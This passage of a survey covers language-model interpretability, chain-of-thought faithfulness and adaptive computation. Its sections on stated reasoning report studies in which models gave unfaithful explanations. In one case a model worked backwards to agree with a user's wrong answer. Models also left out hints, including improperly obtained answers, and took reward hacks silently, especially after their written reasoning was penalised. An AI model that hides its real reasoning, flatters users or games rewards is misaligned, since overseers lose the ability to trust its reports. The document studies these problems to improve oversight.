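Jobs finished about 4 per cent sooner on average with Hu and colleagues' trees than with Decima, but the trees were not the only reason. They chose only which task ran next, while a simple rule divided the processors equally among jobs. When the researchers replaced that rule with Decima's own method of dividing processors, jobs took considerably longer.

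Trees are also easier to correct. Hu and colleagues collected ten cases that Decima handled badly and retrained their trees on the decisions of a simple fair-sharing scheduler. Job times in those cases fell by 1 to 22 per cent, while the average job time on the general workload rose by only about 1 per cent. Training Decima further on the same cases barely helped. Chen and colleagues still used their network to allocate servers, but they used a tree to find unreasonable allocations, which they then corrected in the solver.

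Meng and colleagues warn that a decision tree can't accurately reproduce a network with internal memory, because the tree uses only the current inputs. A tree that performs well may also be too large to read. A tree with ten levels of questions can lead to 1,024 different decisions, and Li and colleagues print only the top two levels of theirs.

A program can still examine every path through such a tree. It could check, for example, that the tree never picks 4,300 kbps when the player has less than four seconds of video stored. Once the tree is in control, the result holds for every input, and fidelity no longer matters because the network no longer makes the decisions. The tree may have inherited the network's faults, as Pensieve's tree did with the missing bitrates, but checking all its paths covers every decision it would make.

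If the network stays in control, inspecting the tree proves something only about the tree. In the VPN example, one could have proved that the tree's answers depended on only three bytes. The network matched the tree on every test case, yet it kept giving the same answers after those bytes had changed.

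## Language models: stated reasons compared with internal computation

A video controller can't describe its own decisions, so engineers fit a model such as a decision tree to explain them. A language model can write its own explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared one such explanation with the model's internal computation. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the sum 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

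They found two calculations running in parallel inside the model. One estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, and no step they found corresponds to carrying a 1.

The model's explanation is therefore plausible but not faithful. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again with the follow-up question included and found the same calculations, so the model had not switched methods for the conversation. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic through a separate process. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that a text generator trained on human explanations would produce explanations like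 this.

The school method works just as well for checking the sum, but it is a poor guide to the mistakes the model might make. Adding 32 and 57 involves no carrying, so a reader who believed the explanation would not expect an answer that is wrong by ten. But if the model estimated the sum at 83, the nearest number ending in 9 would be 79, not the correct 89.

### Tracing the calculation

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and a large set of neurons then processes the information at each token. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers didn't try to read them directly. They used a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, which has roughly these steps:

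1. Train a replacement model that reproduces the neurons' output with more readable units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time. The replacement for Haiku had 30 million of them.
2. Look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas" or "the sum ends in 5".
3. Run a prompt and measure the gap between the replacement and the original. Add "error nodes" that fill this gap exactly, and copy the original's attention patterns.
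4. Draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the arrows show how strongly one feature affects another.
5. Prune the graph by removing nodes and arrows that contribute little to the answer, and group related features by hand.
6. Change the features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Within one prompt, the effects on a feature add up, much like the contributions to a Smart Check score. Leaving out fixed offsets, the input to a feature is

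$$h = \sum_s a_s w_s + e$$

where a_s is the activity of an earlier feature s, w_s is the strength of its connection for this prompt, and e is the contribution of the error nodes. Suppose the earlier features contribute 6 and the error nodes contribute 4. The graph then leaves two-fifths of the input unexplained. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size shows how much of the explanation is missing.

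The sixth step matters most because the graph describes the replacement model, not Claude. Haiku answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the original model used the state as an intermediate step, though the researchers found that it also used a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

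The researchers also tested the addition features on a task that wasn't written as arithmetic. Haiku was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active, and the model gave the year as 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the year changed to 1998, which has the last digit expected from the new feature's label.

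The technique holds features in the earlier layers at values the researchers choose, so effects within those layers match the graph automatically and don't count as support for it. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output, which can contradict the graph.

The researchers also report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. A graph can also show a chain of effects that doesn't exist in the original model. The evidence therefore supports narrow claims, for example that the answer "Austin" depended on features for Texas on this prompt. It doesn't establish that Claude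 adds all pairs of numbers in the same way, and a prompt without a readable graph may involve different calculations.

Outsiders can check some of this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs on models whose parameters (the learned numbers) are public, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes tests of that software on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Claude's parameters are not public, so a customer who wants to trace one of its answers has to rely on Anthropic.

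### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku wrote its explanation of 36 + 59 after it had answered, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. A chain of thought can contribute, because the model writes it before the answer and uses the text so far to produce each new token. The model can therefore do part of the calculation in the text, as a person might on paper.

Lindsey and colleagues traced three such cases. The first problem was to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. Haiku wrote that the root was 0.8, and the graph showed it computing the root. The second problem replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which is too hard for the model to compute internally. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article on the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the chain of thought described using a calculator, but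 the graph showed Haiku guessing.

In the third case, the researchers kept the cosine and added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and agreed with the user's answer. The graph showed the model working backwards from the 4 to the cosine that would produce it. The true cosine is about 0.755, which gives 3.78 and an answer of 3.

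In the first and third cases, the model wrote almost the same line, stating that a quantity equals 0.8. It had calculated the value in one case and chosen it to please the user in the other, but a reader couldn't tell which from the text. Three cases can't show how often each happens, and tracing thousands of answers by hand would take too long.

### Mentioning a hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, found a way to test many more answers without looking inside the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint as a reason, and corrected the results for answers that would have changed by chance.

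The researchers used six kinds of hint. In one, the user said a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Others put the answer in the question's metadata, or marked the right option in worked examples with a visible pattern. Two hints gave the model something it arguably shouldn't use: grading code that revealed the answer, and a message saying someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access.

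Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used them, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with public weights, did so in 39 per cent. Both were reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. For the two improper hints, the figures fell to 20 and 29 per cent. The chains that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

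In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of the prompts. In five of the six sets of tasks, it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

The design is strong because the change of answer is evidence of the hint's influence that doesn't depend on the text. The results establish that leaving a factor out of a chain of thought is weak evidence that it had no influence. If a loan officer asked one of these models to assess Dora's application and the reasoning never mentioned her nationality, the officer couldn't conclude that nationality had played no part. Running the application again with a different nationality would provide better evidence. But the hint experiment only tests whether the reasoning omits one influence, and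 the rest of the reasoning might still describe steps that the model needed.

### When a model has to write things down

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that took several steps to work out. The models then almost always showed in writing how they had used the hint. METR argues that the original experiment's figures were low because its hints were easy to use, since a model can follow "the answer is C" without writing anything about it. On this account, written reasoning is far more informative about behaviour that requires it.

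*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tests whether a model needed its chain of thought by cutting the text short or inserting a mistake into it, then having the model finish. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the text probably wasn't producing it. How much the answers depended on the text varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended on it less.

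METR's argument seems right, but it supports a conditional claim. If a model fails at a task without written reasoning and succeeds with it, then some of the information it needed passed through the text. This can be true even if some of the sentences are inaccurate. In the cosine example, the model needed the written 0.8 to reach 4, but the text concealed where the 0.8 came from.

As models improve, they also need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks. Haiku could already go from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing the middle step. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in its chain of thought. The same update cites an OpenAI finding that problems in GPT-6 Astra's behaviour are harder to detect from its chain of thought than they were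 with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the reason may be recurrent depth, a technique that lets Astra do some of its reasoning outside the written sequence, according to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

The figures of 25 and 39 per cent therefore describe two models from early 2025 and may be too high or too low for those of late 2026. METR's more encouraging result may not hold for newer models either. Mythos 5.2 might be able to use a hint without writing out its steps, even if an older model could not. A developer who relies on the argument from necessity would have to show, for each new model, that it still can't do the task without writing out its steps.

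### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can make a chain of thought less faithful without changing the model's abilities. In October 2026 Google reported an example from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

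Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. During training, language about hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a hack became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

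A rough calculation shows how this could mislead someone who monitored the run by reading the reasoning. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start, 11 of them silently. If the 26 per cent rise is a fair measure of all shortcuts, it took 126 in a similar period at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but someone who only counted hacking-related words would have seen those words fall by more than half and might have decided that the penalty was working.

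Google also did a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the written reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this was one small run, and no part of it went into a model that Google released. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a post introducing the report, Dragan and Popa use the result to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

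Training can also put indirect pressure on the chain of thought. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on models with public weights that learned to hack their training tasks. In some runs, the researchers added a KL penalty, a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's output. These models still learned to hack, but their chains of thought described honest attempts at the problem. One possible reason is that the penalty kept the text close to what the original model would have written, while the reward for hacking was large enough to change the final answer.

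Given both results, a developer's report that its staff read the chain of thought and found no sign of shortcuts is weak evidence if training rewarded or penalized what that text said. The developer should therefore specify how it trained the model, just as a claim about the Perseverance scheduler should specify which protections were running beneath it.

### Reading the neurons themselves

The graphs for Haiku needed a replacement model because most researchers believed that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network must represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron represents several. Turner, Wu and Batson still treated neurons this way in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026).

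In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped collect. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

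In a language model, each neuron adds its activation, a single number, multiplied by a fixed list of numbers:

$$\text{contribution} = a \times w$$

When a is positive, the neuron adds w, and when a is negative, it subtracts w. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and examines them separately. Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron at first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together.

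The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so someone could count it as having one job or three. Cammarata says the number is only a rough indication and included it because early readers wanted one.

A description that predicts something is better evidence than one that merely sounds right. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe each neuron they studied in another Qwen model. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text makes this fairly easy, since even a vague description of a *Titanic* neuron would rule out most passages. In a harder test, the researchers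 switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations simulated from its description, which undid 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion with a different test. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, is active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't include the name.

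Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron adds using the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, so many of them have to be changed before the model gets the fact wrong. Most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact.

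These results weaken the argument that a replacement model is needed. Neurons are part of the model that people use, so an explanation in terms of neurons doesn't need error nodes to account for differences between a replacement and the original. But a neuron's label is still a summary, and it can leave out something important, as the automated description left out "John".

### Readable parts, and very many of them

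Knowing what each neuron does is different from knowing how a model reaches an answer. Tigges and colleagues kept the most active neurons for each token and switched off the other 92.2 per cent, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This still left 320 neurons in each layer for every token. By comparison, MYCIN had fewer than 500 rules in total, and outsiders found them hard to modify.

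The problem is worse in larger models, because they need more neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, repeated the measurement on 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many per token.

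*Media Monitor* reports two other criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Potts was responding before the November papers appeared, and those papers supply much of the testing the essay lacked. Hilton's objection still applies, because labelling a model's neurons leaves most of their interactions unexplained.

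Two leading research teams no longer treat a complete account of a model's computation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. Lindsey's update of December 2026 describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its cause.

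Neurons are already somewhat useful for such work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons that respond to harmful text as detectors. These generally did better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. An auditor doesn't need a perfect label for this, because if a neuron suggests that a certain phrase triggers bad behaviour, the auditor can type the phrase and see what the model does.

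The same study examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Internal evidence suggested that most of the methods tested hid the knowledge without removing it, even though the models gave wrong answers on tests. Such evidence may be most valuable in cases like this, where it counts against a claim that test scores appear to support.

### Tracing a medical question

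MYCIN could print the rule behind each question it asked a doctor. Lindsey and colleagues tried to recover something similar from Haiku. They gave Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should check for. Haiku's answer was visual disturbances, with the explanation that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that disturbed vision could mean it was becoming severe.

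This time the stated reason matched the graph. The prompt didn't contain the word "pre-eclampsia", but features for it were active. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. They then activated features for disturbed vision and for protein in the urine, another sign of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

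A doctor who read only Haiku's explanation would have had a plausible reason without knowing whether the model had actually used it. The graph made it likely that the model had, and the intervention confirmed that its choice of question depended on pre-eclampsia. These findings cover one textbook case. In the study's example about a sudden headache, features for meningitis were active although meningitis was not a likely diagnosis. The researchers say that the model seems to use many rules of thumb at once, some less medically sound than others.

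A hospital that wanted to use Haiku would also need to know whether its questions lead to better diagnoses. Traces couldn't show that for MYCIN either, so its developers had to test its prescriptions separately.

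## Whether a language model's computation matches the difficulty of the task

Users who can't see inside a language model can often see how long it reasoned before answering, or how many tokens it used. There is mixed evidence that a large number means the question was hard, and poor evidence that it means the answer was carefully reached, although some users assume both.

### How a model varies its effort

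An ordinary language model sends every token through the same layers, so a comma gets about as much computation as the answer to an equation. Adaptive computation refers to methods that vary this amount.

A looped model applies the same block of layers to each token several times. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) studies looped models with a "halting head". This is a small extra layer that gives the probability that the token should stop after each pass. An easy token might stop after two passes and a hard one after eight.

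A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Most of these models use the same number of experts for every token, so the router's choice affects which weights process a token but not how much computation it gets. Some variants use more experts for some tokens than for others.

A model can also write a longer or shorter chain of thought. Each extra token requires another pass through the model's layers, so a chain of 8,000 tokens takes far more computation than one of 200.

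Even a simple count of passes can mislead, because the average number a halting head predicts can be well below the number the model runs. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the head predicts an average of 3.7 passes for a token but assigns 18 per cent probability to the eighth and last pass. The usual rule stops a token once the cumulative probability reaches 90 per cent. After seven passes it is only 82 per cent, so the model runs all eight. In one model trained by a common method, the head predicted an average of 3.74 passes per token, but the model ran an average of 7.76.

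A different training method reduced the actual average to 2.83 passes per token. But when the model processed 32 texts together, the average rose to 4.40 because each step had to wait for the slowest token. A developer who reports "passes per token" should therefore specify whether the figure is the number predicted, the number run for each token, or the number run for the whole batch.

### When another token is worth its cost

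Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, give a rule for how long a model should reason. The value of spending n tokens on a question is

$$U(n) = P(\text{correct} \mid n) - \lambda C(n)$$

where P(correct | n) is the probability of a right answer with n tokens, C(n) is their cost, and λ sets how much accuracy one would give up to reduce the cost. The model should continue as long as a few more tokens add more to the first term than to the second.

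Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, provide figures to try this on. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition (AIME). If the model tried to finish before it had used its budget, they inserted the word "Wait" to keep it going. Suppose that 1,000 tokens cost as much as either 0.5 or 2 percentage points of accuracy are worth:

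| Tokens | Accuracy (%) | Value with cheap tokens (0.5 points per 1,000) | Value with expensive tokens (2 points per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| 2,000 | 33.3 | 32.3 | 29.3 |
| 4,000 | 46.7 | 44.7 | **38.7** |
| 6,000 | 43.3 | 40.3 | 31.3 |
| 8,000 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 34.0 |
| 12,000 | 56.7 | **50.7** | 32.7 |
| 20,000 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| 24,000 | 60.0 | 48.0 | 12.0 |

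For the same problems, the best budget is 12,000 tokens if tokens are cheap and 4,000 if they are expensive. The length of the reasoning therefore depends on the price of tokens as well as on difficulty.

The dip in accuracy at 6,000 tokens is a difference of one problem out of 30, so it may be chance. But a model that stopped as soon as the next step didn't improve accuracy enough to justify the cost of its tokens would stop at 4,000, even if tokens were cheap. One long chain also isn't always the best way to use a given number of tokens. When the researchers divided 24,000 tokens among three attempts and a final call that combined them, accuracy was 70 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a single chain.

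The rule also doesn't imply that the hardest questions should get the most tokens. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grouped mathematics questions by how often a model answered them correctly. The length of the reasoning mattered mainly for questions the model got right between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. It made little difference on the easiest questions, which the model nearly always got right, or on the hardest, which it nearly always got wrong. If no amount of reasoning will produce the right answer, the best number of tokens is zero. A model that followed the rule perfectly would use very few tokens on both trivial and hopeless questions, so a short chain of thought could indicate either kind.

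### From long reasoning to a hard question

When a language model reasons for longer, we can infer that the question was hard only if harder questions make that model compute more and other influences on the length of its reasoning are small or known. The question must also be similar to those on which someone has tested this link. To conclude that the model reached its answer carefully, we also need evidence that the extra computation improved the answer.

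Some evidence links the length of a model's reasoning to the difficulty of the task. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which de Varda and colleagues compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. Across seven types of task, the correlation was 0.97. Within a single type, it averaged 0.57, so reasoning length accounted for only about a third of the variation in people's times. Length is therefore much better at predicting which type of task is harder than which of two problems of the same type is harder, such as two logic puzzles.

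Hu and Wang tested two open models from OpenAI. Harder arithmetic problems, such as those with more digits or more numbers to add, led to more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. This counts against the suggestion that the models write at length whatever the problem. They also raised the models' effort setting from low to high, and the correlations with human times barely changed. They conclude that training determines how a model distributes its effort, and that the setting only sets an upper limit. That may be right, but the setting hardly changed how long the models reasoned on arithmetic, so this was a weak test of what happens when effort changes.

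The link between a model's computation and a task's difficulty also varies with the task and the model. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found the link in problems that require choosing the best explanation, even after controlling for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found it in one model, o4-mini, on tasks with made-up words, but found no general match across models.

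Factors other than a task's difficulty can have a large effect on how much computation a model uses. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when one option was presented as the default. The model may have used the extra tokens to evaluate the default, but a user who saw only the bill might have thought the choice had become harder.

### Tasks with a known difficulty

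It is hard to test whether a model gives the next word of an email the right amount of computation, because nobody knows exactly how much that word needs. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks whose difficulty can be controlled. In one, the model evaluates an arithmetic expression written with the operators first and gives the remainder after division by 23. For example, "− + × 3 4 20 5" means 3 × 4 + 20 − 5, or 27, so the answer is 4. An expression with twice as many operators needs twice as many steps. In another task, the model lists everything that a chosen item in a network depends on, which takes more work in a larger network. The paper also uses 23 standard computing problems, such as sorting lists of different lengths.

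The researchers trained small looped models called ANIRA, most of them limited to six passes per token. One version, ANIRA-E, sets the number of passes for each token before the loop begins. The other, ANIRA-O, calculates a stopping probability after each pass and stops when the total of these probabilities reaches one half. Training penalised wrong answers and extra passes, but gave the models no information about difficulty.

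ANIRA-E and ANIRA-O both learned to use more passes on harder problems. In the network task, the number of passes ANIRA-E used depended mostly on the size of the network. For ANIRA-O, the number also depended on its progress so far in the search, such as how deep into the network the search had reached. This difference makes sense, because ANIRA-E has to set the number of passes before the search starts.

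Another task used an artificial language, in which some points in a sentence are more ambiguous than others. The researchers ran a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, and recorded how much work it did at each token. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of passes the models expected to use:

| Measure from the parser | ANIRA-E | ANIRA-O |
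|---|---|---|
| Possible continuations under consideration | 0.666 | 0.456 |
| Phrases completed at this token | −0.264 | −0.111 |
| Additions performed | 0.618 | 0.463 |
| Multiplications performed | 0.645 | 0.490 |

The correlations all have the signs the researchers expected, including the negative one for completed phrases, which leave less ambiguity. They are moderate at best. That doesn't necessarily mean the models allocated passes badly, because a model might process a sentence differently from the parser, and different tokens might be hard for it.

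The extra computation did not make the models reliable on new sizes of problem. On the computing problems, the number of passes still increased with the size of the input, but accuracy fell sharply at sizes missing from training, even those between sizes the models had trained on. The models had apparently learned solutions for particular sizes rather than a general method. Someone who saw only that a model used more passes on a longer list might wrongly conclude that it was sorting the list correctly.

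With ordinary language, the link between passes and difficulty disappeared. The researchers added both mechanisms to a looped version of a Llama model, with up to eight passes, and tested it on school mathematics questions:

| Questions | ANIRA-E accuracy | ANIRA-E passes | ANIRA-O accuracy | ANIRA-O passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.70% | 6.060 | 43.68% | 4.108 |
| One extra clause | 24.06% | 6.004 | 23.02% | 4.105 |
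| Two extra clauses | 5.80% | 5.982 | 5.08% | 4.001 |

Two extra clauses made the questions so hard that the models got nearly all of them wrong, yet the average number of passes per answer token fell slightly. That average therefore did not reflect the added difficulty, though a model could still have used more computation on a harder question by writing a longer answer.

How much computation a model uses on each kind of token also depends on its training data. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), a model trained on simple stories used the most passes on numerals, while one trained on educational web pages used the most on words.

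### Where the link broke in mazes

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) argue that the length of written reasoning depends mainly on how similar a problem is to the training data. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training set contained 500,000 mazes, all generated by Wilson's algorithm.

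For each maze, the training text included a log from A\*, a standard search program that explores the most promising squares first. The log recorded each square that A\* considered or explored, followed by the correct path. The log's length is proportional to the number of operations A\* performed, which gave the researchers an exact measure of difficulty.

The model found a correct path through 80 per cent of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, and its written searches tended to be longer on mazes where A\*'s searches were longer. But it solved only five of 100 grids with no walls. On some of the easiest, it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without producing a valid path. On mazes from a very different generator, the length of its search had no visible relation to their difficulty.

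The experiment shows that a model can write what looks like a search without adjusting the search's length to the problem. It is weaker evidence about commercial reasoning models, which train on far more varied problems and are rewarded for right answers, whereas this model only learned to imitate logs. This model also failed on 95 per cent of empty grids, so its behaviour on them may reveal little about how a working model allocates computation.

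### Training a model to choose its effort

Training can also aim directly at matching effort to difficulty. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each response with one of three labels: NoThink, Short or Long. A right answer earned a reward that depended on the label and, for NoThink and Short, shrank as the response grew:

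| Tokens after the label | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wrong answers received no reward. During training, an answer also counted as wrong if it came more than 1,024 tokens after NoThink or more than 3,000 after Short.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the mean response length fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens and accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent. (The paper's detailed results give the lengths as 4,743 and 2,810.) The model mostly chose NoThink for the easiest problems and Long for the hardest, although it was never given the difficulty ratings.

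The savings were also larger for easier questions on other mathematics tests. Responses became 13 per cent shorter on the difficult AIME problems and 76 per cent shorter on GSM8K, a set of school problems. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.1 to 78.1 per cent, or about 66 more wrong answers in 1,319 questions. The model often correctly treated a question as easier than a competition problem, but it sometimes stopped too soon.

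Choosing the effort for each question was still more accurate than always being brief. On GSM8K, the version of the model that could choose got 78.1 per cent right and averaged 459 tokens, while a version that always gave Short responses got 75.6 per cent right and averaged 440.

The labels did not always describe what the model did. In an earlier attempt that used only the labels Short and Long, on a number puzzle called Countdown, responses labelled Short averaged about 1,000 tokens, the same as those labelled Long. Extra reasoning rarely helped the model solve a puzzle it would otherwise have failed, so training didn't reward using the labels differently, and the model soon settled on one of them. Later limits on response length tied the labels to the model's behaviour. A developer who wants to show users a label such as "brief reasoning" should check that the responses are brief.

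Rewarding longer responses has caused different problems. When He and colleagues did this, later increases in length coincided with more repetition. In the *CODA* experiments, rewarding length even in wrong answers made responses longer but no more accurate.

Kassenaar and colleagues' result is compatible with the maze experiment, since training shaped the link between length and difficulty in both cases. Unlike the maze model, their model kept that link on problems both easier and harder than those it had trained on. But they tested it only on mathematics, so "Long" may not identify a hard legal question.

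### What effort figures can support

Effort figures are most useful for estimating cost. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7 per cent of the cost of running a model with reasoning switched on. A customer can therefore estimate much of the bill from the provider's token count, if that count is accurate. Token counts also help predict how long a user will wait, if the model and hardware stay the same.

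Comparing the same model on the same questions is fairly safe, as with MATH-500 before and after Kassenaar and colleagues' training. Comparing different models is riskier. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2 consistently used the most tokens on a set of puzzles, but GPT-5 used the fewest and was the most accurate at every level of difficulty. Across all runs, token count was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with a measure of how efficient the reasoning was.

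A high token count also isn't evidence that a particular answer is right. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) sorted answers from eight model variants into five groups by length. On four sets of mathematics and science questions, longer answers tended to be less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.59. The length of the reasoning may not have caused the errors. Each group mixed easy and hard questions, and models tend to answer hard questions at greater length and get more of them wrong.

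Chen and colleagues propose measuring the share of tokens whose predictions settle only in the model's last layers. This share had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, though the correlation was negative for some models. But their models run every token through every layer, so the share doesn't measure how much computation the model used.

A model may write some of its reasoning after it has effectively settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier questions, researchers could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activity well before the written reasoning revealed it. The remaining text still takes time and money to generate, but its length is poor evidence that the model worked through the question carefully.

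*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes how many reasoning steps a model needed from how many it wrote. It defines a question's difficulty for a model as the smallest number of reasoning steps after which the model can give the right answer. If a model wrote 40 steps but could have answered correctly after three, the difficulty is three. Measuring this requires knowing the right answer, so developers can do it on test questions, but users can't do it for questions they don't already know the answer to.

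## Model routing and token bills: checking what a provider reports

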